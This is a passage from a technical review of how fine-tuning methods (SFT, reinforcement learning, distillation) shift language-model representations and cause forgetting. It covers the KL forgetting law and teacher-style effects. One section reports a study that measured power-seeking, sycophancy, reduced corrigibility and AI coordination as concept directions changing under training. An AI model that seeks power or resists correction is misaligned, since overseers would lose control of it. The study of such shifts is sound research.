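Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which activations vary most. Researchers project the activations onto the first one or two of these directions and measure how far the average moves. This misses movement in every other direction and opposite movements that cancel in the average.

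Measures of neighbourhood structure compare how similar the activations for different inputs are to each other before and after training. They don't detect a rotation of all the activations together, even though it might change what later layers compute.

These measures can disagree completely. Suppose input A has the activation (1, 0) and input B has (0, 1):

| Change | Average cosine distance | Movement of the average | Change in similarity of A and B |
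|---|---|---|---|
| Both vectors double in length | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| A and B swap places | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both move to (0.5, 0.5) | 0.29 | 0 | 1 |

In the last case, the average is unchanged, but later layers can no longer use these activations to distinguish the two inputs.

### How new facts disturb old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, studied facts that a model knew before fine-tuning but gets wrong afterwards. In one experiment, they taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B a set of 10,000 invented facts, each pairing a made-up place with a real country. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. They then measured cosine distance at a middle layer for real places whose countries the model already knew.

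| Training | Hidden-state drift | Drop in accuracy on known places |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, realistic names | about 11% | 10 points |
| SFT with self-distillation, realistic names | about 5% | 3 points |
| SFT, random identifiers | about 5% | 2 points |

A drift of 11% corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees, and 5% to about 18. All three runs reached 5% within the first epoch, and Kaplan and colleagues attribute this early drift to learning the question format. Only SFT on realistic names continued to drift. It also changed neighbourhood structure more, with an average change in similarity of 0.07, compared with 0.02 for self-distillation. The known places had therefore moved relative to one another rather than only shifting as a group.

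Kaplan and colleagues use "self-distillation" to mean something different from the on-policy method described earlier. They freeze a copy of the model early in training and penalize the model for moving away from that copy's output distribution on the training data. The model writes none of the text, and the invented facts remain the targets of the ordinary SFT loss. The result shows that keeping a model's outputs close to its earlier ones also steadies its activations. This is indirect evidence about self-generated text, because the source of the text never varied.

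Limiting weight movement did not work as well as self-distillation. An L2 penalty on distance from an earlier snapshot left the drop near 10 points. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting, but the model then learned the new facts less well. In another experiment, with real facts, accuracy on known facts ended at 78% after SFT, 81% with the L2 penalty, 83% with a Fisher-weighted penalty and 91% with self-distillation. The model learned about 93% to 95% of the new facts in each case. Kaplan and colleagues had no access to the pretraining data, so they estimated the Fisher weights from a sample of known facts, and a better estimate might have helped.

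They explain the damage by treating the model as a memory in which each place has a key vector k and each country an output vector u. A training step on a new fact adds approximately

η(u_answer − ū) k_newᵀ

to the memory, where η is the learning rate and ū is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The effect on an older fact is proportional to the overlap between keys, k_new · k_old. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan slightly towards Greece. A random identifier produces an equally large update, but its key overlaps less with Milan's.

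Kaplan and colleagues tested this with two intermediate kinds of name. Before training, the four kinds had average cosine similarities to real cities of 0.45, 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71. After training, accuracy on known places had dropped by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, respectively. All four runs used the same kind of answers and the same kind of loss, so drift depends heavily on the prompts as well as on the targets. A fair comparison of teacher and self-generated text must use the same prompts for both.

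### Concept directions

Average drift doesn't show which abilities or habits changed. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) tracked seven concepts: refusal, sycophancy, stereotypes, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), self-awareness, power-seeking and coordination with other AI systems. They trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on maths or programming, using SFT or GRPO.

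For each concept, they collected examples with and without the behaviour, such as sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies, and averaged the activations of each group. The concept direction is the difference between the two averages. They divided its length after training by its length before. A ratio below 1 means the two averages have moved closer together. The ratio stays at 1 if the direction only rotates, and it can also fall if all the activations shrink.

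SFT shortened several of the directions, including those for refusal and power-seeking, while GRPO mostly preserved them. The directions for stereotypes and coordination stayed fairly stable under both. Behaviour also changed more after SFT, with an average absolute change of 5.0 points on the alignment tests, compared with 1.5 after GRPO.

Changes in these ratios correlated with changes in behaviour for all seven concepts. The strongest correlation was for power-seeking (r = −0.95) and the weakest was for coordination (r = 0.57). For refusal it was 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 0.92. A correlation can be negative because the direction represents the absence of a behaviour or because the two scores run in opposite directions. The data come from related runs of only four models, so the intervals are probably too narrow. The runs also used different training methods, so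 part of each correlation may reflect a general difference between SFT and GRPO.

SFT and GRPO differed in several ways besides the source of the targets. SFT used the datasets' reference solutions, while GRPO used the model's own answers, a reward and a small KL penalty. Learning rates and numbers of steps differed too. The sum of the learning rates over all steps is a rough upper limit on how far Adam can move a weight. If the SFT schedule decayed to zero, that limit was about 4.7 times as high for SFT as for GRPO on maths, and about twice as high on programming. Each combination of model, method and dataset was run only once.

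The same study also made a cleaner comparison by adding a KL penalty to SFT while keeping the data and settings fixed. For Qwen 2.5 3B trained on maths, the refusal ratio was 0.87 with a weak penalty and 0.92 with stronger ones. As in the hallucination study, constraining the outputs reduced internal change even though the training text came from the same source.

### What the smaller shift under reinforcement learning consists of

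In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues used PCA to compare models trained on maths. They projected each layer's average activation onto two components and averaged the coordinates across layers to give each model one central point. Models trained with reinforcement learning shifted least, whether the test inputs were maths problems, other reasoning tasks or tasks that needed no reasoning.

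Agreement across three kinds of input makes the result more convincing, but averaging over inputs and layers can hide large movements that cancel out. As in the concept study, the two groups of models differ in training method as well as in the source of their training text.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied what changes when the shift is small. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a large set of more interpretable features, on the original model and its reinforcement learning checkpoints together, so each feature had the same meaning throughout training.

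In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, most of the change involved about ten features. The largest change in a feature's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, close to the output. The features that grew stronger mostly represented arithmetic symbols, step breaks and mathematical formatting. When answers had to be correct and in the required format, adding these features to the original model's activations raised the original model's score from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. The score changed much less when the format didn't matter.

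The drift may therefore be small partly because the model had little to learn. Longer training did improve the reasoning itself, raising the score without the format requirement from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues tracked only reinforcement learning, so their results can't show whether SFT would have moved the model further while teaching the same format.

### Changing who wrote the text

Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the effect of the training data's source in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters to reach the right answer after part of their reasoning had been tampered with. Each model both inserted the errors and learned to recover from them.

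Successful recoveries were rare at first, so GRPO had little to reinforce. The researchers added a second loss that made short repair passages more likely. These repairs were written either by GPT-5 or by the model itself, with both the correct and the corrupted passage in its prompt. Training then removed the correct passage from the prompt, so the model's own repairs were off-policy too, but the model assigned them much higher probability than GPT-5's repairs of similar length.

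On a fixed set of TruthfulQA questions, which test for common misconceptions, training on GPT-5's repairs caused a larger principal-component shift and a larger loss of accuracy than training on the model's own repairs. Models also learned the task less well from GPT-5's repairs, so greater learning does not explain the larger drift. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on grade-school maths problems with corrupted reasoning rose from 13.8% to 61.4% with GPT-5's repairs and to 98.2% with its own.

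The two runs differed in little besides the source, but they did not see identical data. The model's corruptions adapt to what it has learned to repair, so the training problems would have diverged as one version improved faster. Both versions also used GRPO on the model's own answers throughout. The result therefore concerns the source of an extra imitation loss, and the effect might be a different size in ordinary SFT.

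### Movement at equal accuracy

A model that learns more of a new task may also change more, so the most informative comparisons hold accuracy on that task constant. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the representations of SFT and reinforcement learning models with similar accuracy by running random Wikipedia paragraphs through them. They scored how well each model preserved the original neighbourhood structure, where 1 means no change. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT.

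Because the paragraphs were unrelated to the new task, a learned answer format is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The SFT models had learned from outside text, but the loss and the use of wrong answers also differed, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap depends on who wrote the text. The hallucination study matched the learning of new facts more closely by using the same text, and still found about twice as much hidden-state drift without the output penalty. Models with equal accuracy can therefore differ in how far their internal representations move.

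There is much less evidence on how far the weights move at equal accuracy. The results in *The Path Not Taken* suggest that higher accuracy does not explain SFT's larger changes in the principal directions, since SFT did no better on the task. They do not show how the text's author affects the total distance the weights move. No published comparison appears to measure that distance for teacher text and self-generated text with the same prompts, loss and optimizer, stopping at the same accuracy. Such a test would need to store the weights in float32 and try several learning rates for each source, because a lower rate or fewer steps can shorten the distance regardless of who wrote the answers.

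## Does distance from the original model predict forgetting?

Output drift predicts forgetting well in some experiments and badly in others. In a small image classifier, one measure of drift accounts for nearly all the variation in forgetting. In language models, the same measure usually separates reinforcement learning from SFT, but it often ranks two SFT runs in the wrong order. The theory behind the measure also has gaps, but it explains why a teacher's correct answers can be much further from a model than the model's own correct answers.

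### The KL law

Shenfeld and colleagues propose what they call an empirical forgetting law. If π₀ is the original model and π the fine-tuned one, forgetting depends on the average of

D(π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))

over prompts x from the new task. A single curve should relate this KL divergence to forgetting, whatever the training method or settings. The law would explain why GRPO lost so little in their trade-off curves, since it reached the same accuracy while staying closer to the original model.

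Earlier researchers had linked forgetting to changes in a model's outputs on old tasks. Those changes are hard to measure for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list everything it could do before fine-tuning. The law's measure uses prompts from the new task, which developers always have, so they can compute it during training.

Searching for such a law takes hundreds of runs, which would be expensive with language models, so the researchers built a small substitute called ParityMNIST. A neural network sees a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset and names a digit, and any answer with the same parity as the image counts as correct. For an image of a 6, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all score equally. Many language tasks also have many acceptable answers to one question.

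The researchers first trained the three-layer network on 500 images each from ParityMNIST and FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images. In this stage, each digit image had a random label of the right parity. They then trained the network on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

They compared GRPO, with and without a KL penalty, to SFT on several sets of labels. In one set, every even digit was labelled 0 and every odd digit 1. In another, each even digit was randomly labelled either 0 or 4, and each odd digit either 1 or 5. They tried 15 learning rates and saved checkpoints during training, which gave about 500 data points per method.

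A quadratic curve in the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The two sets of SFT labels led to different trade-offs between accuracy and forgetting, but the results for both fell on the same curve. The fit was looser for the language models (R² = 0.71), which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in their estimates of KL divergence and accuracy.

### Other measures of change

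Some relationship between drift and forgetting is unsurprising, because longer training and higher learning rates increase both. That should help every measure of change, though, and most of them did much worse on ParityMNIST:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, new model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between outputs | 0.56 |
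| Weights, L1 norm | 0.34 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted L2 norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Activations, L1 distance | 0.52 |
| Activations, L2 distance | 0.55 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The spectral norm of the weight change is its largest singular value.

Large weight changes sometimes caused no forgetting, and small ones sometimes caused a lot. The curve relating activation changes to forgetting was different for each training objective, so the same amount of activation change could accompany different amounts of forgetting.

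The two KL measures scored almost the same, so these results give little reason to prefer one direction over the other. The L2 distance between outputs did no better than the activation measures, perhaps because it barely changes as a probability approaches zero. For example, if a label's probability falls from 0.16 to 0.001, its squared difference is about 0.025, and it stays about the same if the probability falls further to 0.0001. That further fall raises the label's contribution to KL(original ‖ fine-tuned) from 0.81 to 1.18.

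Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the direction of each training update with the direction that would most increase the loss on clothing images. Updates that caused a larger KL change on digits tended to point more in that direction. This links the law to the training process, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't explain why a larger KL change goes with more forgetting.

### Labels chosen to stay close

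If KL divergence determines forgetting, SFT should cause little forgetting when its labels require little drift. To test this, the researchers constructed "oracle" labels. For each image, they considered the distributions that gave only correct answers, found the one closest to the original network's output, and sampled labels from it.

SFT on these labels retained more accuracy on clothing than GRPO did, and gave the best trade-off of any method tested. In a related test, a new network trained with SFT on the outputs of a network that had learned by reinforcement learning matched its teacher's accuracy on both tasks, within noise. Chen and colleagues saw a similar result in language models when they used saved GRPO answers for SFT.

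The oracle test is stronger evidence than the fitted curve because the researchers changed the labels and kept the SFT loss. But oracle labels have other advantages besides leading to a small final KL divergence. The network already gives them fairly high probability, so they produce smaller gradients, and they preserve a variety of correct answers. The test can't separate the effects of these properties from the effect of the small divergence.

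### The closest model that always succeeds

Filtering a model's own answers leads to a nearby target for a simple mathematical reason. Fix a prompt, and let p be the original model's probability of answering correctly. Let q be any distribution that contains only correct answers. For each correct answer y, π₀(y) = p × π₀(y | correct), so

D(q ‖ π₀) = Σ q(y) ln(q(y) / π₀(y))
= D(q ‖ π₀(·| correct)) + ln(1/p).

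The second term doesn't depend on q. The first is zero only if q equals the original model's distribution over correct answers, which we can get by sampling from the model and discarding wrong answers. Filtering therefore gives the distribution closest to the original that produces only correct answers, and its distance from the original is ln(1/p). If the original model is correct with probability p = 0.25, that distance is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural).

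A teacher's answers can be just as correct and much further away. In this invented example, the original model has three ways of writing a correct answer:

| Answer | Original model | Own answers, filtered | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, usual wording | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0 |
| Correct, second wording | 0.049 | 0.196 | 0 |
| Correct, teacher's wording | 0.001 | 0.004 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0.750 | 0 | 0 |
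| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 1.39 | 6.91 |

The filtered answers and the teacher's answers are always right, but matching the teacher's requires 5.52 more nats of drift than matching the filtered ones. All of that extra drift changes how the model expresses a correct answer. The difference can be far larger over a long text, since ten tokens that each have a probability of 0.05 contribute 30 nats in total.

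The same calculation applies to the parity labels. Suppose the network initially assigns a probability of 0.16 to each even digit and 0.04 to each odd one for an input of 6. Always answering 0 is 1.83 nats from this starting distribution, choosing equally between 0 and 4 is 1.14 nats away, and choosing equally among all five even digits is 0.22 nats away.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified model of reasoning, in which reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works and SFT strengthens only those in its demonstrations. In its experiments, SFT on solutions from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base. The paper attributes this to the Qwen student being more compatible with the teacher, but the students' earlier training also differed. The Qwen model trained with SFT even outscored the reinforcement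 learning models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions outside the training task.

### Where repeated filtering leads

Reinforcement learning doesn't move to the filtered distribution in one jump. It takes a small step, samples from the changed model and filters again. Shenfeld and colleagues describe this as alternating between two operations:

1. Find the always-correct distribution closest to the current model, qₜ, by discarding wrong answers.
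2. Find the available model πₜ₊₁ that best fits it, by minimizing D(qₜ ‖ πₜ₊₁).

Their theorem states that, even without a KL penalty, this process converges to the available model with the smallest D(π ‖ π₀) among those that always succeed. The theorem assumes a finite set of possible answers, a reward of 0 or 1, and a convex family of available models.

In the proof, the convexity condition means that the models form an exponential family. Averaging the log-probabilities of any two models in the family, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, must give another model in the family. The researchers acknowledge that neural networks of a fixed design generally don't have this property. The proof also requires that each fit be exact or that the errors add up to a finite total.

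The theorem also assumes that every model in the family gives every possible answer some probability, and that at least one model always succeeds. These assumptions can't both hold if any wrong answer is possible. Language models meet the first, because a softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so they can't meet the second. The theorem is therefore better understood as describing a limit that training might approach.

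Lambert points out in *Lecture 10* that reinforcement learning exactly minimizes a reverse KL divergence only when it includes a KL penalty. Without one, sampling from the current model merely biases training towards nearby solutions. In Lambert's example, a 7-billion-parameter model is trained with GRPO and no penalty. Its KL divergence from the original model rises and then fluctuates, while its reward keeps improving.

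Once sampling noise has changed the model's original mixture of correct answers, a right-or-wrong reward does not restore it. This may be why SFT on oracle labels caused less forgetting than GRPO.

The theorem also depends on the reward, so it doesn't cover every method in which the student writes the text. In on-policy distillation from an external teacher, the student is trained to match the teacher's distribution, no matter who writes the prefixes. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compared distillation on student-written text (on-policy) with distillation on other text (off-policy), keeping the KL objective and learning rate the same. Off-policy distillation caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every matched comparison. With forward KL, a lower learning rate removed most of the forgetting at similar accuracy. Sampling from the student is therefore not enough to keep it close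 to the original model if the targets come from elsewhere.

### The two directions of KL divergence

The theorem is about minimizing D(new ‖ original), but the law uses D(original ‖ new). If the original model gave wrong answers a probability of 0.75 and the new model gives them zero, D(original ‖ new) is infinite. By that measure, every model that always succeeds is infinitely far from the original, including the one that filtering produces.

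In practice, some chance of failure remains. The following figures assume that p = 0.25 at the start and that training changes only the balance between correct and wrong answers:

| New failure rate | D(new ‖ original) | D(original ‖ new) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.32 | 2.89 |
| 0.1% | 1.38 | 4.62 |
| 0.01% | 1.39 | 6.35 |

The first measure levels off at ln(1/p). The second grows by about 1.73 each time the failure rate falls by a factor of ten, even though the model's behaviour hardly changes. A model that becomes very reliable at the new task could therefore appear to have drifted far, whether or not it has lost other abilities.

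The mismatch does less harm in comparisons at equal accuracy. If the new model fails with probability ε, the law's measure is

p ln(p/(1 − ε)) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/ε) + p D_c + (1 − p) D_w,

where D_c is the KL divergence within correct answers and D_w is the divergence within wrong ones. The first two terms are the same for every model with that failure rate. The total is smallest when the model keeps the original proportions within each group, and the same solution minimizes the other direction. So at a fixed success rate below 100%, both measures agree about which model is closest. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) uses this decomposition, and takes the law as an assumption, in its argument that self-distillation can cause excess drift.

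The definition of the oracle labels has the same problem. The appendix to *RL's Razor* defines them by minimizing D(original ‖ labels) with no errors allowed, but this divergence is infinite whenever the original network gives a wrong label any probability. Dropping the terms for wrong labels fixes this and again gives the filtered distribution.

### Gaussians with one peak or two

Chen and colleagues set out to explain why language models forget more under SFT than under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. This is puzzling because SFT minimizes a mode-covering divergence, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes a mode-seeking one. One might expect a mode-covering method to keep more of what a model already knows, and a mode-seeking one to abandon old behaviour for new.

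They used bell curves to investigate this. The ideal final distribution had an old peak at −3, which held 75% of the probability and represented existing knowledge, and a new peak at 3.5, which represented the new task. They measured retention as the share of the old peak's area that the trained distribution still overlapped, and learning as the same share for the new peak. Training with forward KL used samples from the new peak, as SFT does, while training with reverse KL used samples from the model.

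In the first simulation, the model was a single bell curve that began near the old peak. By the time its overlap with the new peak had grown by 0.9, the model had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. Forward KL caused less forgetting, in line with the usual intuition, because it stretched the curve and left slightly more of it over the old peak.

In the second simulation, the model started with two peaks, one near the old peak and a spare at 0.5. Reverse KL moved the spare peak to the new task and left the old one largely intact. Forward KL also took probability from the old peak, and lost 0.12 of the overlap for the same gain. At a lower learning rate, forward KL failed to learn the new peak.

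Chen and colleagues argue that a language model resembles the second case, because it already has many kinds of behaviour and can change one without changing the others. But when they placed the spare peak 4 to 6 units from the new task instead of 3, training with reverse KL also caused forgetting.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove why forward KL takes probability from the old peak. Let β be the share of the model's probability on old behaviour. If old and new behaviour don't overlap and the training data contain only the new kind, the loss is

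ln(1/(1 − β)) + D(new data ‖ the model's new component).

The first term is 1.39 at β = 0.75 and falls to zero at β = 0, so training can always lower the loss by removing old behaviour, even if the model has already learned the new task perfectly. With reverse KL, the target includes a share α of old behaviour, and moving β away from α raises the loss.

The comparison in this proof is uneven, because the target for reverse KL includes the old behaviour and the data for forward KL leave it out. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that if a fraction λ of the SFT data is old, forward KL settles at β = λ and no longer removes the old peak. Some of reverse KL's advantage in this model therefore comes from information about the old behaviour, which replay can also provide.

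The simulation is also a loose analogy for language models because it puts old and new behaviour in one distribution, where raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other. A language model has a separate distribution for each prompt, so raising the probability of a chemistry answer after a chemistry question doesn't directly lower the probability of a poem after a request for one. Training on chemistry can make the model worse at poems only by changing weights that both tasks use, and the simulation doesn't represent shared weights.

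### Testing the law on other language models

Chen and colleagues also tested the KL law on their two smaller models. They estimated D(original ‖ new) from 100 examples of the target task and compared it with the average drop on other tasks. Self-SFT used the initial model's own correct answers, and SFT used those of a larger teacher.

| Model and target task | Self-SFT KL | Self-SFT drop | SFT KL | SFT drop |
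|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4 | 6.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 | 25.3 | 1254.7 | 24.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 6.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 | 19.5 | 846.6 | 29.5 |

In all but the two IFEval rows, four of the six, the run with the larger KL divergence forgot less. Each row compares runs with the same model and task, so differences between tasks can't explain this result. But some of the gaps are small, and 100 examples give only a rough estimate.

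GRPO fits the law better. In every row, its KL divergence was at most a seventh of that of either kind of SFT, and its drop was never more than 1.6 points. Over all 18 runs, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, and the rank correlation was 0.54. A straight-line fit to KL divergence therefore accounts for only about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

The scale of the KL divergence also varies widely between tasks. Training the Llama model on Countdown with GRPO produced a divergence of 70.6 and no forgetting, while the Qwen model lost 14 points after Self-SFT on MMLU with a divergence of only 3.0. A developer therefore can't use one KL threshold to predict forgetting for every model and task.

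Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the law on models that learn from documents. They trained the models on either KUP, a set of invented news articles that contradict what the models know, or BioASQ, a set of biomedical texts. They correlated KL divergence on the training domain with forgetting on instruction following (IFEval) and competition maths (MATH).

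| Model and training documents | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, news | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedical | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, news | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

All four correlations are positive for the news articles, but three of the four are negative for the biomedical texts. Each correlation uses only six data points, so any value between about −0.8 and 0.8 could easily be due to chance. The biomedical texts also generally caused less forgetting, so there was less to predict. The results neither confirm nor refute the law outside tasks with checkable answers.

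### Can one number be enough?

Nie argues that no single measure of drift can predict forgetting, because such a measure leaves out which prefixes the model was corrected on. The same change in outputs might do less damage if the model learned it on prefixes it wrote itself. The evidence comes from Qwen3-0.6B-Base trained on grade-school maths, with retention measured as the average share of its original score that the model keeps on two other benchmarks.

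| Training | Drift | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Mild SFT | 0.00956 | 100.1% |
| Harsh SFT | 0.01093 | 82.6% |
| On-policy distillation from the mild SFT model | 0.01470 | 98.1% |
| On-policy distillation from the harsh SFT model | 0.01092 | 95.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.01098 | 99.0% |

Harsh SFT, distillation from the harsh SFT model and reinforcement learning drift almost exactly the same distance from the original model, but their retention ranges from 82.6% to 99.0%. The run that drifted most lost less than 2%.

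These figures don't directly contradict the KL law, because Nie measured drift as a maximum mean discrepancy instead of a KL divergence. This measure compares two sets of texts by their average position in a space of features, which here reflect only which words appear. A model could start making arithmetic mistakes with very little change in vocabulary, or change its vocabulary without making any. Four of the five drift values also fall within a narrow range, and with one small model it is hard to tell the differences from noise. The experiment is good evidence against using word-based drift to predict forgetting, but only suggestive about drift in general.

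Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a case where KL divergence did not predict which model forgot more. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on science questions with reinforcement learning and with SFT. The reinforcement learning model forgot less, even though its KL divergence from the original was larger. They propose that preserving the model's internal circuits matters more. They identified 297 attention heads (parts of the network that pass information between tokens) as important in the original model, and about 68% of these remained important after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after SFT.

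Their design makes this hard to interpret. They started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so the final model's total drift includes both stages. They measured KL divergence on prompts from the old tasks, whereas the law uses prompts from the new task, and the paper gives no KL values. They identified the important heads using chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, so those heads could survive even if the circuits behind older abilities did not.

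### Measuring drift on old prompts

Forgetting has a firmer mathematical connection to KL divergence on old prompts. If answers score between 0 and 1, a change from distribution P to distribution Q can lower the average score by at most the total variation between them, which is at most √(D(P ‖ Q)/2), where D is the KL divergence. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this inequality to bound how much performance a model can lose on an earlier task, given its KL divergence on that task's prompts.

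The guarantee is too strict to predict forgetting. It rules out a loss of more than 5 points of accuracy only if the KL divergence over a whole answer is at most 0.005 nats, which is an average of 0.00001 nats per token for a 500-token answer. A model that changed only the opening phrase of its answers would exceed this limit without losing any accuracy.

The KL law has no such guarantee, because drift on chemistry prompts doesn't limit drift on programming prompts. It can predict forgetting only if the two tend to rise together. This seems more likely when runs share a model and a task, as they did on ParityMNIST, than across different tasks.

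*CRAFT* (2026) compares the two choices of prompt on a small scale. Its method leaves a model's weights unchanged and learns edits to the model's activations, with similar tasks sharing the same edits. For pairs of tasks that had to share edits, the researchers ranked the expected damage by a distance based on KL divergence. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the distance measured on the older task's data had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the actual damage, while the distance measured on the new task's data had a correlation of −0.24. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, neither version predicted the damage (0.14 and −0.13).

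In another *CRAFT* experiment, tasks with a larger KL divergence caused less forgetting, with a rank correlation of −0.65. This doesn't contradict the law, which concerns the final model. The method keeps a smaller share of the edits from tasks that drift further, and the researchers measured the divergence before that reduction. Any later merging or scaling of an update therefore requires a new measurement.

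KL divergence on the new task is most useful to developers as an early warning when they compare runs with the same model and prompts. A run that drifts ten times as far as another is worth a closer look, but a 20% difference means little. Developers can also measure drift on a few hundred general prompts, which takes only some extra text generation and scoring and covers some of the behaviour they want to keep. Neither measurement can replace testing the old abilities directly, because a harmless change of wording can produce as much KL divergence as a serious error.

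## Is the damage done by surprise or by style, and can it be undone?

Much of the damage seems to come from the model taking on a teacher's way of reasoning, which it uses less well than its own. Surprising tokens do harm partly because they carry the teacher's style, but even very surprising text can be almost harmless. The damage is often reversible. A little training on the model's own earlier replies can restore most of the lost scores, which suggests that the abilities were still in the weights.

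### What the two explanations predict

According to the surprise explanation, teacher text does harm because the student gives many of its tokens a low probability. Those tokens produce large gradients, which disturb weights that other abilities depend on. If so, any equally improbable text should do about as much harm, regardless of its content.

According to the style explanation, the student learns to write like the teacher but reasons badly in that style. A model's reasoning style is the phrases, notation, order of steps and checks it habitually uses to solve a problem. Reinforcement learning trained the student to reason in its own style, and it may have had little training in the teacher's. If this explanation is right, the damage should be worst on problems that need long written reasoning, and should fade when the student returns to its own style.

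### Training on another model's chat replies

In a May 2026 study, researchers tested these explanations on "off-model" SFT, which is SFT on text that a different model wrote. They trained several Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models on teachers' replies to Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then tested each student on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) later built on the study's results in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*.

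The students mostly kept their scores on MMLU and IFEval, but some did much worse on olympiad problems and MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. The loss varied widely between student-teacher pairs, and on MATH-500 it was larger for harder problems. An MMLU answer is a single token, while the maths problems usually take a long chain of reasoning. Removing the few simple maths problems from the Alpaca data made no difference, so the students had not just copied bad solutions.

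Weak teachers don't fully explain the loss either. Qwen models also got worse after training on replies from two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A line fitted to all the student-teacher pairs predicted a substantial loss even when student and teacher were equally capable.

The other tests bear on surprise, on style or on both:

| Test | Result | Bearing |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each teacher text's perplexity with the loss | Weak correlation | Against surprise |
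| Train on a teacher's lists of three-digit numbers | Higher perplexity than chat, much less damage | Against surprise, for style |
| Train on the student's text in one prompt mode and a teacher's in another | Damage only in the teacher's mode | Against general damage to the weights |
| Train on replies without reasoning, then test with reasoning switched on | Less damage | For style |
| Train on the model's own replies in pirate speech | Little or no damage, except on IFEval | Against surprise |
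| Show the teacher's replies in the training prompt, then remove them for the test | Less damage for some students | Fits both |

In the test with two modes, a label in the prompt marked which mode the student was in. After training, the student solved maths problems as well as before in its own mode but worse in the teacher's. This rules out the simplest version of the surprise explanation, in which large updates act like random noise on the weights. The student's own text may also have protected its abilities, as replay does, but that can't explain why the same weights did badly in only one mode. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the Qwen students again got worse only in the teacher's mode, but Llama 70B got worse in both.

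For the pirate test, the model wrote replies under an instruction to talk like a pirate, then trained on them without the instruction. Many pirate words are presumably very improbable without that instruction, yet the model's maths scores barely changed. Its IFEval score fell because that benchmark directly penalizes some features of pirate speech. Since pirate speech is a style too, the harmful kind of style must be narrower than tone or vocabulary. A model can talk like a pirate and still set out and check its work in the usual way.

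The last test in the table is harder to interpret. During training, the prompt included ten of Llama 8B's replies to other instructions. This partly protected Qwen 235B and DeepSeek, but helped Llama 70B and Qwen 4B less. Ten replies from a Qwen model gave no protection. The researchers conclude that the student had learned to use the teacher's style only when the prompt cued it. But seeing ten of a teacher's replies also makes the next one less surprising to the student.

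The researchers also tried DPO on teacher text and saw no such loss of ability. They think the teacher's style cancels out when it appears in both the preferred and the rejected reply. But models learned less from DPO, which failed to make one talk like a pirate at settings that didn't damage its other abilities.

With 200 problems, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. The difference between two such scores has a margin of about 10 points, or somewhat less when both models answer the same problems. The tests can therefore detect large drops on olympiad problems, but a student that "kept" its MMLU score might have lost several points. The tests also can't rank teachers or remedies that differ by only a few points. Noise in the measured score drops weakens any correlation with perplexity, so the number lists are better evidence against surprise as the cause of the damage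 than the correlation is.

### A teacher that is always right but prefers certain words

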